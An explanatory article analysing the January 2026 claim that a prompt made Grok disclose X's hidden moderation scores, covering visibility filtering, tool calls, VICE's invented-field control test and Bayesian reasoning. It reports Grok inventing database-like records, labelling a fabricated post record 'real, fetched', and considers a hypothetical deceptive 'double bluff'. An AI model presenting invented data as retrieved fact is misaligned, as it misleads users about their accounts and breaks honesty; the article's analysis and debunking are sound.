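# The claim that Grok revealed X's moderation scores for accounts

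## Background: Grok, and how X limits the reach of posts

X, the social platform formerly named Twitter, has its own chatbot, Grok. In January 2026, some X users said they had found a prompt that made Grok disclose an account's moderation score, a number from 1 to 100 that supposedly recorded how offensive X's systems judged the account to be. The same outputs described how far X was suppressing the account's posts. X did not confirm any of this, according to VICE's *Has Grok Been Tricked Into Revealing What It Really Thinks*.

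The claim combines two separate questions. The first is whether X scores accounts or posts and limits how many people see them. The second is whether Grok was reading X's records when it produced those numbers. Grok could produce convincing scores even if X kept none, or kept them but gave Grok no access.

### Who makes Grok and who owns X

Elon Musk's AI company xAI released the first Grok model in November 2023. By January 2026, xAI and X belonged to the same holding company, XAI Holdings (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI*, 2026). Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought the holding company on 2 February 2026 (Gerut, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing put X and xAI in one AI unit (Axios, *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*, 2026).

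Grok's maker was called xAI at the time of the claim. It became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). In October, Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) of 12 October already use the new name, although the legal entity is still SpaceXAI LLC.

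The users' claim is less far-fetched than it would be for an outside chatbot, because one corporate group ran both Grok and the systems that moderate X. Only engineering and policy separated the two. X says on its help page about Grok that it may share data about a user with xAI to personalise the chatbot's answers, such as the user's public profile, posts, engagement and interests. The examples do not include moderation records, which is some evidence that Grok does not receive them, though X does not present the list as complete.

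The name "Grok" also causes confusion. The same help page refers to features of X "powered by Grok", such as recommendations, and models of the Grok family rank and classify posts. The chatbot is a separate application, so a model that ranks posts can hold or produce information about an account without the chatbot receiving it.

### Public tags and private chats

People on X can question Grok in private, or in public by writing "@grok" in a post or a reply, and Grok answers public questions with a post of its own. Public tagging became possible in March 2025, as heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported. xAI opened the feature to all users that August, with tighter limits for those who do not pay. *Grok in the Wild*, a study of 41,735 such exchanges by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August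 2025. Over the three months of the study, Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that tagged it.

To talk to Grok privately, a user opens it from its icon in X's navigation bar or goes to Grok's own website or app. Other people on X do not see the conversation unless the user shares it. xAI (2025) says in its consumer FAQ that a user can create a public link to a conversation and later revoke it, and that search engines may index a link posted in public. Many of the January reports spread in this form.

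A shared link is good evidence that Grok generated the text, and better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone can edit. It doesn't show that the text is true, and the earlier part of the conversation can greatly affect whether it is. xAI tells users in the same list that they may instruct Grok to play a wizard, and that it will then describe magical situations in a wizard's language. Instructing Grok to play an internal moderation console is the same kind of request.

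### How Grok produces an answer

Grok runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a great quantity of text. The model receives a single stretch of text as its input. This contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the user's latest message. From it the model calculates a probability for every token, meaning a word or a fragment of a word, that could come next:

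P(next token | all the text so far)

The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because the choice usually involves some chance, the same question can produce different answers. This process does not require looking up facts. xAI says that the model does not consult its training data once training is over; it keeps only a set of numerical weights shaped by the training. If a user asks about an account that the model has no information on, the model still calculates probabilities, and some token is still the most likely one.

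A model can get outside information through tools, which are functions, such as a search of posts on X, that ordinary software runs for it. The system prompt or a similar block of text describes the available tools. When a search would help, the model can generate a request in a fixed format instead of an answer. Software outside the model recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues predicting tokens from the text, which now includes the results, and its answer tends to follow them.

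X describes two such functions for Grok, a search of public posts and a search of the web, and says that Grok itself determines whether to use them. The user therefore does not control whether a search takes place. The answer does not prove that one did, because the model writes it token by token either way, and "I checked your account" is a likely sentence after a request for a check, with or without a search. Grok's statements about its own abilities deserve no special trust. Mei and colleagues found exchanges in which Grok said it would follow a user back, which it cannot do.

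Checking whether Grok had read a record requires the log of its tool calls or an independent copy of the record to compare with its answer.

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. The term does not imply intent to deceive. VICE describes it more strongly than usual, as the model giving the information it thinks people want, even if it knows the information is false. A model can output a wrong number simply because nothing in its input determines the right one. Both companies warn of the problem. X says Grok may "confidently provide factually incorrect information" and advises users to verify its answers.

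The January outputs came in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values that programs use to exchange data. A small example:

```
{ "account": "example_user",
  "posts_last_month": 310,
  "favourite_colour": "green" }
```

These values are made up, but any program would still accept the lines as valid JSON. The format governs where the brackets, quotation marks and commas go, and doesn't require the values to come from a real source. Language models are trained on a vast amount of JSON and write it fluently, so a model with no connection to a database can still produce a block of fields that looks like a database printout.

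*Grok will share detailed responses from X's API* describes a February 2025 conversation in which Lee, a software engineer, asked Grok for data in the format that X's API (the interface through which outside programs request data from X) would return. Grok produced a JSON profile of Elon Musk with plausible field names and a follower count of 208,300,000, and said it had approximated some of the counts. When Lee asked it to request Musk's private likes, Grok wrote out a complete refusal from X's server, with headers and a time stamp, and described this as a simulation. Lee still took the conversation as a sign that Grok would share every detail of the data it received from X.

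In that conversation, Grok quoted a post that it attributed to Musk and dated to that same evening, 25 February 2025, and gave its identification number as 1830381351871635877. This number can be checked because X's post numbers contain the time of posting. Dividing one by 2 to the power of 22 gives the number of milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. The number Grok gave works out to 1 September 2024, almost six months too early, so it cannot have come from the record of that post, although the words may well have come from a real search. A single answer can thus mix retrieved and invented material, with nothing in its tone or layout to show which is which.

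### Removing a post and limiting its reach

A platform can take down a post it objects to. On X, according to the company's *Our range of enforcement options*, this means hiding the post behind a notice and preventing the author from posting again until they delete it or appeal, so the author is almost certain to notice.

X can leave a post up but limit its reach, the number of people X shows it to. Hiding a post in some places or showing it less, without deleting it, is called visibility filtering. X says it may keep a post out of search results, trends and recommended notifications. It may also remove the post from the Following timeline and from the For You feed, the main timeline, which a ranking algorithm fills with posts from accounts the user follows and from others. It may move a reply down the list of replies, or turn off likes and reposts. In the most severe form, people can find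 the post only on the author's profile. The author still sees the post as usual and may notice little change.

Visibility filtering was already in use when Twitter, as the company then was, made it the centre of its stated policy in 2023 under the slogan "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach". The idea was to keep posts that break the rules available in many cases but to make them harder to find. The announcement contained an admission: like other platforms, Twitter had "not historically been transparent" when it limited a post in this way. It promised to attach public labels to such posts, telling both author and readers which policy the post might have violated. (A label, more generally, is any tag that the platform's systems attach to a post or account and that can trigger visibility filtering; users do not see all of them.)

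At first, the public labels covered only posts that might violate the policy on hateful conduct, and Twitter planned to add other policies later. Authors who disagreed with a label could send feedback, but Twitter did not guarantee that it would reply or restore the post's reach. X's current help page says that authors can appeal against a label.

### What X says about reach today

X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* is the fullest statement of the present policy. It first states that X does not block, limit or remove content because of an individual's views or opinions, then gives five groups of reasons why some people may not see a post.

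1. The post violates the X Rules.
2. Other users have blocked or muted the author, muted a word in the post, or set filters on their notifications.
3. X's ranking of posts for quality and safety places it low, or the system collapses it as a potentially abusive or low-quality reply.
4. X is running an experiment that happens to limit it.
5. The post breaks a law, X judges it to be "low quality", its systems identify it as spam, or there is a technical fault.

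Only some of this broad list concerns misconduct. X promises a public label for violations of its rules, but it makes no similar promise to authors whose posts rank low, fall into an experiment or count as low quality, a term it does not define. X's separate help page on notices to users lists no notice for these cases either. Users call it a shadowban when a platform limits an account's reach without telling the account holder. By that definition, several practices on X's list would qualify, whatever the reason for them.

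The passage on ranking comes closest to the January claim. X says it combines many signals from people's behaviour, such as who blocks or mutes whom, to determine continually "how each account should be ranked". X therefore acknowledges that it evaluates accounts as well as single posts, but it does not say that it gives accounts a number from 1 to 100 or measures their offensiveness. X lists separate enforcement options against whole accounts, which are suspension, a temporary read-only mode, and requiring the owner to confirm a phone number or email address.

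### Why users suspect shadowbans

A drop in views does not show whether X has limited an account's posts. If posts that usually draw 2,000 views each draw only 800 this week, X may have limited them. The followers may also have lost interest in the subject, been asleep, or been reading about an election. A change to the ranking algorithm may have favoured video that week, or one large account may have stopped reposting the author. To tell whether X limited the posts, the author would need to know how many views they would have had without a limit, which no author can observe.

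The two kinds of cause also reinforce each other. If people mute an author, the author first loses views from those people. X says it also treats muting as a signal, and it may then rank the author lower for others. This makes it hard to separate audience indifference from suppression.

Ordinary circumstances can produce enormous differences in views. In the sample that Mei and colleagues collected, half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. They attribute part of the gap to the fact that the users who called on Grok had fewer followers than the original posters and typically did so 7.8 hours after the original post, when most readers had moved on. A user whose posts got as few views as Grok's replies might easily conclude that X was hiding them.

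Users had some reason to be suspicious, since the company had admitted to limiting posts without saying so. But in January 2026 they had little to check their suspicions against. X didn't begin testing the Under the hood report, a file that counts the labels on a user's account and posts, until August. People could ask Grok, and they did. Mei and colleagues identified a role that users gave the chatbot, which they named "Platform Insider", and found that it often involved questions about moderation. Users asked whether X had banned certain words, whether a public figure's post broke the rules, and why X was censoring their own accounts.

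## What users reported in January 2026

In January, users shared a prompt that asked Grok to fill in a field called "Semantic_Contextual_Scoring_OHI_V3" for an account. Grok replied with JSON that looked like X's internal file on the account, with entries for what it posted, which kinds of offensive content X had flagged, and how heavily X was limiting its reach. VICE reported that one user compared the result to seeing their own secret police file.

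VICE credited the trick to bored tech analysts and other enthusiasts on X, but did not report who first used the field name or where it came from. Grok's fluent response to the name would be some evidence for the claim if the name had leaked from X's code or from an employee. But if a user made it up or copied it from an earlier Grok response, the exchange shows only that Grok will comply with a technical-sounding request.

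The article most likely appeared in January 2026, because VICE wrote that Grok was due on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, late that month. It ends with an invitation to follow Ben Ditto on Instagram, which suggests that Ditto wrote it.

### What the name was supposed to mean

VICE took "semantic contextual scoring" to mean that the system tries to work out what a post means in context, not just which words it contains. Grok expanded OHI as "Online Hostility Index". VICE found no public documentation of that term outside Grok's outputs.

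VICE looked for a possible source of the scoring in social science. Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, researchers at Aarhus University, have published a paper on why some people are hostile in online political discussions, and the Pew Research Center has a Social Hostilities Index, which concerns religious and social tensions offline. VICE thought Bor and Petersen's work might have inspired the scoring, but couldn't say whether programmers or Grok itself had come up with it.

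The only evidence for such a connection is a shared word and a shared subject. "Hostility" is an obvious choice for the H in an acronym that comes up in a conversation about offensive posts. A language model asked to explain an acronym will usually find words to fit, and Grok did so even for one that VICE had made up.

### The fields

VICE's article describes seven items in the outputs. It worked out most of their meanings from the names.

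| Item | What it would mean, on VICE's reading |
|---|---|
| `hidden_reputation_score` | A rating attached to the user's ID, which may affect how far posts travel and how easily people find the account |
| `for_you_push_level` | Whether the account's posts come up in the For You feed |
| `current_reach_suppression_severity` | How strongly X is limiting the account, from "None" to "Extreme" |
| `search_visibility` | If "Suppressed", people who do not follow the account cannot see its posts |
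| `reply_deboost_active` | If "true", replies to the account are hidden by default |
| Subscription status | Whether the user pays for X Premium |
| Advertising eligibility | Suspended for flagged accounts |

None of these is clearly the moderation score. The most likely candidate is `hidden_reputation_score`, but a high moderation score is supposed to mean an offensive account, whereas a high reputation is normally good, so a score of 85 could be good or bad. The score from 1 to 100 is the most striking part of the claim, but VICE's article contains less evidence for it than for the other parts. VICE gives verdicts on ten accounts and doesn't quote a number in any of them.

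Some of the readings are doubtful even if the fields are real. The name `search_visibility` suggests that X keeps an account out of search results, which is much milder than hiding its posts from everyone who does not follow it. `reply_deboost_active` could mean that X ranks the account's own replies lower under other people's posts. In VICE's version, other people's replies to the account disappear, which is a different penalty that affects different people.

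On the milder readings, both fields match measures that X describes on its public help pages, as does the one about the For You feed. This makes the outputs more believable, but it is poor evidence that Grok had access to internal data. People have written about shadowbans on Twitter and X for years, and a model trained on web text could name the usual measures without seeing any records. The word "hidden" in `hidden_reputation_score` is also a little odd. The engineers who named the field would be able to see the score, so "hidden" sounds more like a suspicious user's word than an engineer's. This is only a hint, because programmers do sometimes use "hidden" for values that an app does not display.

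Identifying a paying account takes no inside knowledge, because paying accounts normally carry a visible blue check. VICE noticed that the outputs described some blue-check accounts as throttled and inferred that X could be more lenient with people who pay. This doesn't follow, because showing leniency would require comparing paying and non-paying accounts that post similar things.

VICE lists these categories of flagged content, and says the list is not complete:

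- hate and harassment
- promotion of antisemitic content
- misinformation
- incitement to violence
- ethnic or religious stereotyping
- dehumanisation and conspiracy theories

VICE puts advertising eligibility on the same list, although losing it is a penalty, not a kind of content. It does not explain whether the item concerns buying advertisements, having them appear next to one's posts, or earning money from them.

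The categories overlap a good deal. A post claiming that Jews secretly run the banks could fit at least four of them. Real moderation systems can have overlapping labels too, but a company has good reason to keep its categories distinct if it wants to count violations or penalize each type differently.

### The accounts VICE checked

VICE first asked Grok about its own account. Grok flagged no problems and described consistent journalism on health, pop culture, space exploration and technology that followed X's guidelines. Anyone could have written that description after scrolling through VICE's posts.

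A large account opposed to the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, did worse. Grok placed it under hate and harassment for tying criticism of Israel to anti-Jewish tropes, and added that its posts had "Limited amplification outside existing nationalist audience". The hate and harassment label is a judgement on public posts. X does have data on amplification, but most people would guess the same about an account with a nationalist following.

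Grok said that a large gore account posted clips of accidents, fights and occasional executions, with warnings, country flags and links to a website. All of that is visible to the public. Grok then wrote that the account faced "significant algorithmic throttling" and "ongoing monitoring for policy-violating escalations", which are claims about what X was doing. If they are true, Grok either had internal information or guessed correctly.

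Grok's verdict on a climate activist connected to the protest groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil is harder to interpret. Grok noted the account's warnings of mass death, calls for nonviolent resistance and repeated comparisons with the Holocaust. It rated the account's misinformation "Low-Moderate", but in the same line it said the claims had sources and contained no deliberate falsehoods. A system that limits posts has to decide whether a label applies, whereas Grok's answer reads more like a review with reservations on both sides.

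Grok gave a favourable assessment of the actor Danny DeVito, who posts about feeding turtles and eating sandwiches. It still stated that it had found no antisemitic tropes, conspiracies or dehumanisation on his account, and it used almost the same sentence about Mr Uekusa, a Japanese entertainer who pulls tablecloths out from under crockery. VICE concluded that Grok focused heavily on antisemitism. Alternatively, the prompt or the first answer in a conversation may have named these categories, and Grok may then have gone through them for every account. VICE gives the name of the field but not the full wording of its prompts, so readers cannot tell how much the prompts contributed to this focus.

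The wording of other answers suggests how Grok arrived at them. About an account that advertised an AI-girlfriend generator, Grok wrote that X's policies permit consensual adult content "so no severe violations are present", which is an inference from a published rule. In its verdict on dril, a writer of absurd jokes, it quoted the account's profile text and several posts. It ended its verdict on an adult performer by calling it the "unfiltered, optics-neutral assessment based on observed patterns". The word "unfiltered" fits a reply to someone who has asked for an honest opinion better than it fits a stored record, and "observed patterns" suggests that Grok had been reading posts.

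Grok can search public profiles and posts, and could have used them to write most of what VICE quotes. The exceptions are its remarks about throttling, monitoring and restrictions, but even these are what one would expect for the type of account. For example, Grok said X throttles the gore account and restricts the adult ones. None of the quoted replies includes a date on which X acted or identifies a post that X had limited, either of which the account's owner could have checked.

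VICE argued that the outputs were interesting even if Grok had invented them, because they might still reveal what the model "has been trained to notice". If Grok calls one account hateful and another harmless, that is some evidence of how the model judges posts. But its answers depend heavily on the prompt, and they are evidence about the chatbot, not the systems that rank posts.

### How the claim spread

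One of the posts that spread the claim came from Stew Peters, an American far-right broadcaster. Its ID number, 2013848860771144075, dates it to 21 January 2026, at about 05:40 UTC. Within a few days, someone submitted it to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, under the heading "Grok exposes detailed account suppression information". The thread drew nine comments, and most of the commenters thought Grok had made up the data. The site frontpage carries a copy of the thread.

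The most useful comment came from a user who had looked at how Grok produced the analyses. Grok presented the results as internal fields, but the page showed it running a series of searches of earlier posts and listing them as sources. The list of searches is better evidence than Grok's descriptions of itself because it comes from the software around the model, though there could have been another source that the page did not display. The same user added that the results might still resemble a real internal field if X used Grok to create one. Two models of the same family could well produce similar assessments of an account without either having access to the other's output.

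Another commenter objected to the format. The values contained long explanations in prose, and lists appeared as ordinary phrases instead of arrays, the form JSON provides for lists. Many of the categories were slight rewordings of one another. A made-up example shows the difference:

```
{ "flagged_for": "spam, insults and some graphic video (mostly mild)" }

{ "flagged_for": ["spam", "insults", "graphic_video"] }
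```

Both lines are valid JSON, but a program can easily find every account flagged for insults using the second, whereas with the first it would have to search through a phrase that might be worded differently for each account. The commenter thought X's engineers would have complained publicly if they had to maintain data stored like the first.

This is a good reason to doubt that Grok was copying a database record. It is a weaker reason to doubt that Grok received real data and paraphrased it, as language models often do. In that case, Grok would have written the field names and the prose, but some of the facts could still have come from X's data. The visible searches are a simpler explanation for those facts.

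A third user wrote that the data file people can export from their Grok account settings includes a "risk score" that the website does not display. The user did not know whether the score depended on what people write or on other factors, such as using a VPN (a service that hides a user's location). If the report is right, the company keeps at least one undisclosed number about its users. But the score is for a person's Grok account, and companies commonly use risk scores to catch fraud and automated sign-ups. The user did not connect the score with posts on X or their reach.

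One commenter wasn't troubled that the data might be real, because that would mean X was throttling hate speech. X has said since 2023 that it limits the reach of hateful posts. If real, the outputs would still have been news because they described a lasting score for the whole account, which X had never told users about.

The claim may also have reached TikTok. IBTimes UK's *X Algorithm Update Tracks Suppressed Topics, Changing Posting Behaviour* took its main point from a video by @hemu_rahman. According to its caption, the X algorithm "now shows you how censored or suppressed your account is", including details of penalties for past posts and subject matter. The caption urged people to search for their own accounts.

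This sounds a lot like the Grok outputs, but neither the caption nor the article mentions Grok. The article plausibly dates from the turn of the year, since its copyright line reads 2025 and it refers to the penalties that the European Commission imposed on X in December 2025 over the transparency of its advertising. X had no official feature of this kind in January. Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their ...*, reported on a test of one only in August. If the video dates from January, it is likely about Grok's outputs, but the only evidence for this is the timing and the similar wording.

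IBTimes UK presented the video's claim as a change that X had made. It described "new transparency tools" but named no menu, page or setting where users could find them, and the only source it cited for what X now showed was the TikTok commentary. It also suggested that users might change what they posted or delete old posts that they thought were hurting them, which would be needless if Grok had invented the penalties.

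### Responses from X and from Grok

According to VICE, X did not publicly acknowledge the matter or clarify whether the outputs came from its moderation systems. VICE does not say whether it asked the company for comment. Neither VICE nor IBTimes UK quotes anyone from X or xAI, or mentions a reply from Musk or from Nikita Bier, X's head of product. This silence is weak evidence either way, because a company might keep quiet about a leak but might also see no need to respond to every strange chatbot output.

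VICE reported that someone appeared to have patched the loophole for new queries, although people could still read the earlier outputs through shared links. A patch would be weak evidence that the data were real. X would have nearly as much reason to stop Grok from inventing moderation records as to stop it from disclosing them, since both cause trouble with users. There may also have been no patch. Grok's answers vary between attempts, and it can search X, where people were by then calling the data a hallucination. A search for the name of the field could have brought up those posts and changed the answer.

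By the time VICE wrote its article, Grok was responding that the prompt did not return real moderation data. A commenter in the thread on frontpage, whom Grok had classified as a "Clean / Neutral Low-Impact User", quoted a similar response, according to which nothing matched the "OHI_V3" name or the detailed structure, and the output was "essentially role-play or hallucinated".

VICE accepted that the denial might be true, but joked that a model trying to cover its tracks would say the same thing. By that reasoning, no answer from Grok could count against a leak, because even a denial would look like a cover-up. The denial is also weak evidence that there was no leak. Grok generated it in the same way as the scores, and if it could not see X's moderation records, it could not check whether they contained such a field.

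Musk had said something similar about Grok's knowledge of moderation on X in August 2025, after X briefly suspended the chatbot's account and Grok attributed the suspension to its statements about Gaza. He replied that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Its Own Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again*.

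## Tests of whether Grok was reading internal records

### VICE's control test

VICE tested Grok by making up a field name in the same style, "Comparative_Reach_Dynamics_SAP_V4", and asking for that score. Grok returned a similar block of JSON full of moderation data. When VICE asked what SAP stood for, Grok answered "Signal-Amplified Projection".

Scientists call this a negative control, a test in which nothing should happen if the favoured explanation is right. For example, if a metal detector beeps at a plank of wood, its earlier beeps are much weaker evidence of metal.

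The control works because a database lookup depends on exact names. Software asks for the value stored under a name, and if there is no such name it gets an error or an empty result. In a made-up example:

```
lookup("example_user", "reach_level")    ->  "normal"
lookup("example_user", "invented_name")  ->  error: no such field
```

VICE invented the name "Comparative_Reach_Dynamics_SAP_V4", so X almost certainly had no score stored under it, but Grok produced one anyway. Users had believed the January outputs largely because they were detailed and technical, with field names that sounded like an engineer had written them. The output for the invented name had the same qualities, so they cannot distinguish a real record from an imitation.

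Grok's expansion of SAP is the clearest part of the result, because the acronym had no correct expansion. Its earlier statement that OHI meant "Online Hostility Index" is therefore only weak evidence that it was reading internal records.

The test doesn't rule out that Grok had access to moderation records. A model can fetch real data for one answer and invent data for the next. A made-up field name could also bring up real data if Grok had a function that took an account's name and returned its whole moderation record. Either field name could then trigger the same lookup, and Grok might print the real record under VICE's invented heading.

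VICE could have checked this by requesting both scores for the same account. If one output gave the severity of suppression as "None" and the other as "Extreme", at least one would be wrong. The article does not report such a comparison or quote any values from the second output. It also does not say whether VICE started a new conversation for the invented name. If VICE continued the old one, the first block of JSON was still part of the text the model was predicting from and would have served as a template. Grok would still have invented a score, but the template would have made it more likely to do so than in a new conversation.

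### What the result does to the odds

Readers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a result like this should change their minds. The percentages in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Start with a 20% chance that Grok could read X's moderation records. Suppose that a Grok with access would respond to an invented name with a full block of JSON 20% of the time, and would otherwise report that it found nothing. Suppose that a Grok without access would produce the JSON 90% of the time. Now imagine 1,000 cases that fit these assumptions. In 200 of them Grok has access, and in 40 of those it fills in the invented field. In the other 800 it has no access, and it fills in the field in 720. VICE's result matches 760 cases, and Grok has access in only 40 of them:

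P(access | full JSON) = (0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%

The same calculation shows why the original outputs were poor evidence. Suppose "OHI_V3" was a real field, and Grok would return full JSON for it 95% of the time with access and 90% of the time without. Seeing the JSON would then raise the chance of access from 20% to only about 21%. Hundreds of screenshots add little, because Grok would be likely to produce such outputs either way.

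The result of the control depends on the assumptions, as these further illustrative figures show:

| Chance of access before the test | Full JSON if Grok has access | Full JSON if it has none | Chance of access after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 20% | 5% | 90% | 1% |
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 14% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 9% |

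The figures in the second column are the most open to dispute. If Grok had access through a function that returns a whole record regardless of the field name, it would produce JSON for an invented name nearly as often as it would without access. The test would then be nearly worthless, as in the row where both figures are 90%. If a connected Grok would nearly always report that it had found nothing, VICE's result is stronger evidence against access than the first row suggests.

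The third column has better support. In early 2025 Columbia Journalism Review gave Grok-3 quotations from 200 news articles and asked it to identify each one's source. Grok-3 found the right article 21% of the time, gave a completely correct answer in five cases, and never declined to answer. A model that never declines will presumably fill in an invented field most of the time.

By January 2026, however, Grok-3 was no longer the current model. xAI had released Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and reported a lower rate of hallucination. It measured this on ordinary user questions, with web search on, and on 500 biographical questions about people. Neither test measured what the model does when someone asks for a field that doesn't exist. Grok 4.1 may have declined such requests more often than its predecessors, which is the case in the last row of the table.

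A different kind of test would add more evidence than a tenth invented name. Repeated trials with invented names probably aren't independent, so their effects can't simply be multiplied. If they were independent, a second success would cut the chance of access from about 5% to about 1%. But suppose the 20% in the second column means that one in five possible versions of a connected Grok always fills in unknown fields and the other four never do. The first success rules out those four, and every later trial gives the same result whether Grok has access or not.

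The 5% is the chance that Grok could read the records at all. Most users care about whether it read them to produce a particular score, and the chance of that is lower, because a Grok with access could still have made the score up.

### The double bluff

VICE's second explanation for its result was that Grok might be attempting a "double bluff", pretending to hallucinate to cover its tracks. The article is jokey in tone, but its test could not rule this out, because Grok would respond to an invented name the same way whether it was hallucinating or pretending to.

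In the illustrative example, the 20% chance of access can be split into 19% for an honest Grok and 1% for a bluffing one. The bluffing Grok produces JSON for the invented name 90% of the time, the same as a Grok with no access. After the test, the probability of an honest Grok with access falls from 19% to about 5%, while that of a bluffing one rises from 1% to 1.2%. "No access" remains 80 times as likely as the bluff. Testing more invented names won't change that ratio, so the choice between the two depends on how plausible each was before the test.

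The bluff explanation was not very plausible. Grok would have had to print the real record when users asked for "OHI_V3", recognise "SAP_V4" as a trap, and then invent a convincing record and an expansion of the acronym to discredit its own earlier disclosure. A model trying to protect the records could have declined the first request. Grok would also have needed to keep up the plan across conversations with different people, each of which starts without the text of the others. A hallucinating model only has to continue the text in a likely way, as it does with every prompt.

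It is a little easier to believe that xAI staff noticed a leak and told Grok to return fake scores from then on. That would also explain what VICE saw. But telling Grok to refuse would have been simpler, and fake scores would leave users just as angry about being suppressed as real ones.

Grok's later denial that the data were real hardly changes the chance that it had access to internal records either. Suppose, again for illustration, that Grok would deny a leak 70% of the time if it had access and 80% if it didn't. A denial then lowers the chance of access from 5% to 4.4%.

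Grok's record on questions about itself doesn't justify giving its denials much weight. After X briefly suspended Grok in August 2025, the chatbot gave users at least three contradictory explanations, according to Gizmodo. In one, it said that it had made inappropriate posts and that xAI had since removed them and added safeguards. The Daily Beast quoted another reply in which Grok denied the suspension had happened, calling it "likely misinformation". Someone who had seen only one of these replies could have taken it for inside information.

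Grok is also known to pick up gossip about itself from internet searches. In July 2025 xAI explained why Grok 4 had been giving strange replies about itself. As the software developer Willison (2025) reported, a user who asked "What do you think?" could prompt the model to search for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. When asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompts, telling Grok to base its responses on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or xAI. This change addresses borrowed opinions but may do less to stop Grok from repeating supposed facts about X's software that users have posted. Someone who repeated the January prompt might therefore have got a confirmation or denial that came only from other users.

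### What Grok can fetch from X

Outsiders have been able to read at least some of Grok's instructions since May 2025. That month, someone changed its system prompt without authorisation, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* (2025) welcomed the move, "if the company sticks with it".

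The first published set of instructions covered the chat assistant, the version that answers public posts, and two other features. A Chinese repost, Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), reproduces the instructions for Grok 3. According to these instructions, the model can analyse individual X profiles, posts and the links in them, search the web and X for current information, and draw on a memory of the user's earlier conversations. Ordinary users can see all the X material listed there.

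This is moderately good evidence about Grok in the spring of 2025 but weaker evidence about January 2026, partly because the published prompts have not always matched the ones in use. In July 2025 xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts by Grok on a prompt that told it to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Willison looked for that instruction in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. He concluded that xAI's manual updates to the public copy were inadequate.

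The other reason is that the company seems to have stopped publishing the prompts. SpaceXAI's GitHub page, in a version from September 2026 or later, shows that it last updated them on 18 November 2025, so nobody outside the company can check whether the January prompt was different. Someone had also reportedly patched the loophole. If xAI did so by adding an instruction, it did not publish the change there.

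A system prompt may also give only a general description of what a model can do, while a separate block of text defines the tools. The best public account of those is xAI's *X Search* (2026), a page of documentation for programmers who build Grok into their own software. It lists four functions:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `x_keyword_search` | Searches posts for words, with X's advanced search operators |
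| `x_semantic_search` | Searches posts by meaning |
| `x_user_search` | Finds users by name or description |
| `x_thread_fetch` | Fetches a post with its parent posts and replies |

None of the tools looks up an account's moderation record. xAI charges for searches by the number of posts and profiles fetched, so the software has to count them. The programmer also gets a list of every tool call.

The documentation dates from October 2026 and describes the service for programmers, so the Grok inside X may have had different tools in January. But an earlier description of the consumer version largely agrees with it. In August 2025 Joel Latto, a security writer, investigated how useful Grok 4 was for researching accounts from public information. Security Boulevard's *GROKINT* (2025) lists the functions he found, which were keyword search, semantic search, user search and thread fetching, along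 with viewing images and video. The profile details it mentions are the username, biography, follower counts, join date and location. Since the same four functions were recorded five months before the January outputs and nine months after them, Grok probably had them in January too. This doesn't rule out another function that xAI has never documented, and Latto noted that the company had not disclosed how deeply it had connected Grok to X.

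Latto also reported that Grok could not see the details of an account if X had already flagged it as suspicious, which he took to mean shadowbanned. If that is right, Grok had less information about limited accounts, whereas the January claim depends on Grok having had more. His report is hard to reconcile with VICE's outputs, in which Grok described the posts of supposedly throttled accounts at length. Perhaps X had not flagged those accounts in the relevant way, or perhaps Grok's restriction had gone by January. Latto may also have generalised from a few cases, and parts of the list read like Grok's own description of its abilities. On its own, his report about flagged accounts deserves only modest weight.

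Latto's article includes a prompt for detecting scam accounts. It tells Grok to inspect an account and give a verdict with a confidence level, such as 87%, followed by a table with separate verdicts on features such as the profile picture, join date and posting behaviour. Grok complied, and Latto found the results reliable in his own testing. Grok produced the percentages after looking at public data because Latto had asked for them, and did not take them from a database at X. A request for an offensiveness score from 1 to 100 could work in the same way, except that the user thinks the score already exists.

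Lee's February 2025 conversation with Grok is the most detailed attempt to find out what it could access beyond public posts. Grok said it could get data on posts, users, lists, polls, trends, media and Spaces, which are live audio rooms. It said it could not read direct messages, see which posts a user had privately liked, or write anything to X. Lee accepted these limits, though he would have liked to trick it into reading him Musk's messages.

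His evidence for them is weaker than it seems. Grok simulated the server's refusal to release Musk's likes, and when Lee asked again, Grok confirmed that it had made no request. The dates in the refusal also show that it was fake, because a real server would set the request limit to reset in the future. The refusal is dated 25 February 2025, but its reset time, given in seconds since the start of 1970, works out to 25 February 2022.

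Lee's conversation shows only that Grok said its access was restricted, which fits what X's public rules would lead anyone to expect. Lee also had only Grok's word for the data it said it could see. At the end of the conversation, Grok offered to prove that it was not just guessing and printed a record of Musk's latest post, which it described as "real, fetched via my X integration". The post number in that record has a built-in date almost six months too early. Grok had separated its answers into simulated and real, and it included this invented value among the real ones.

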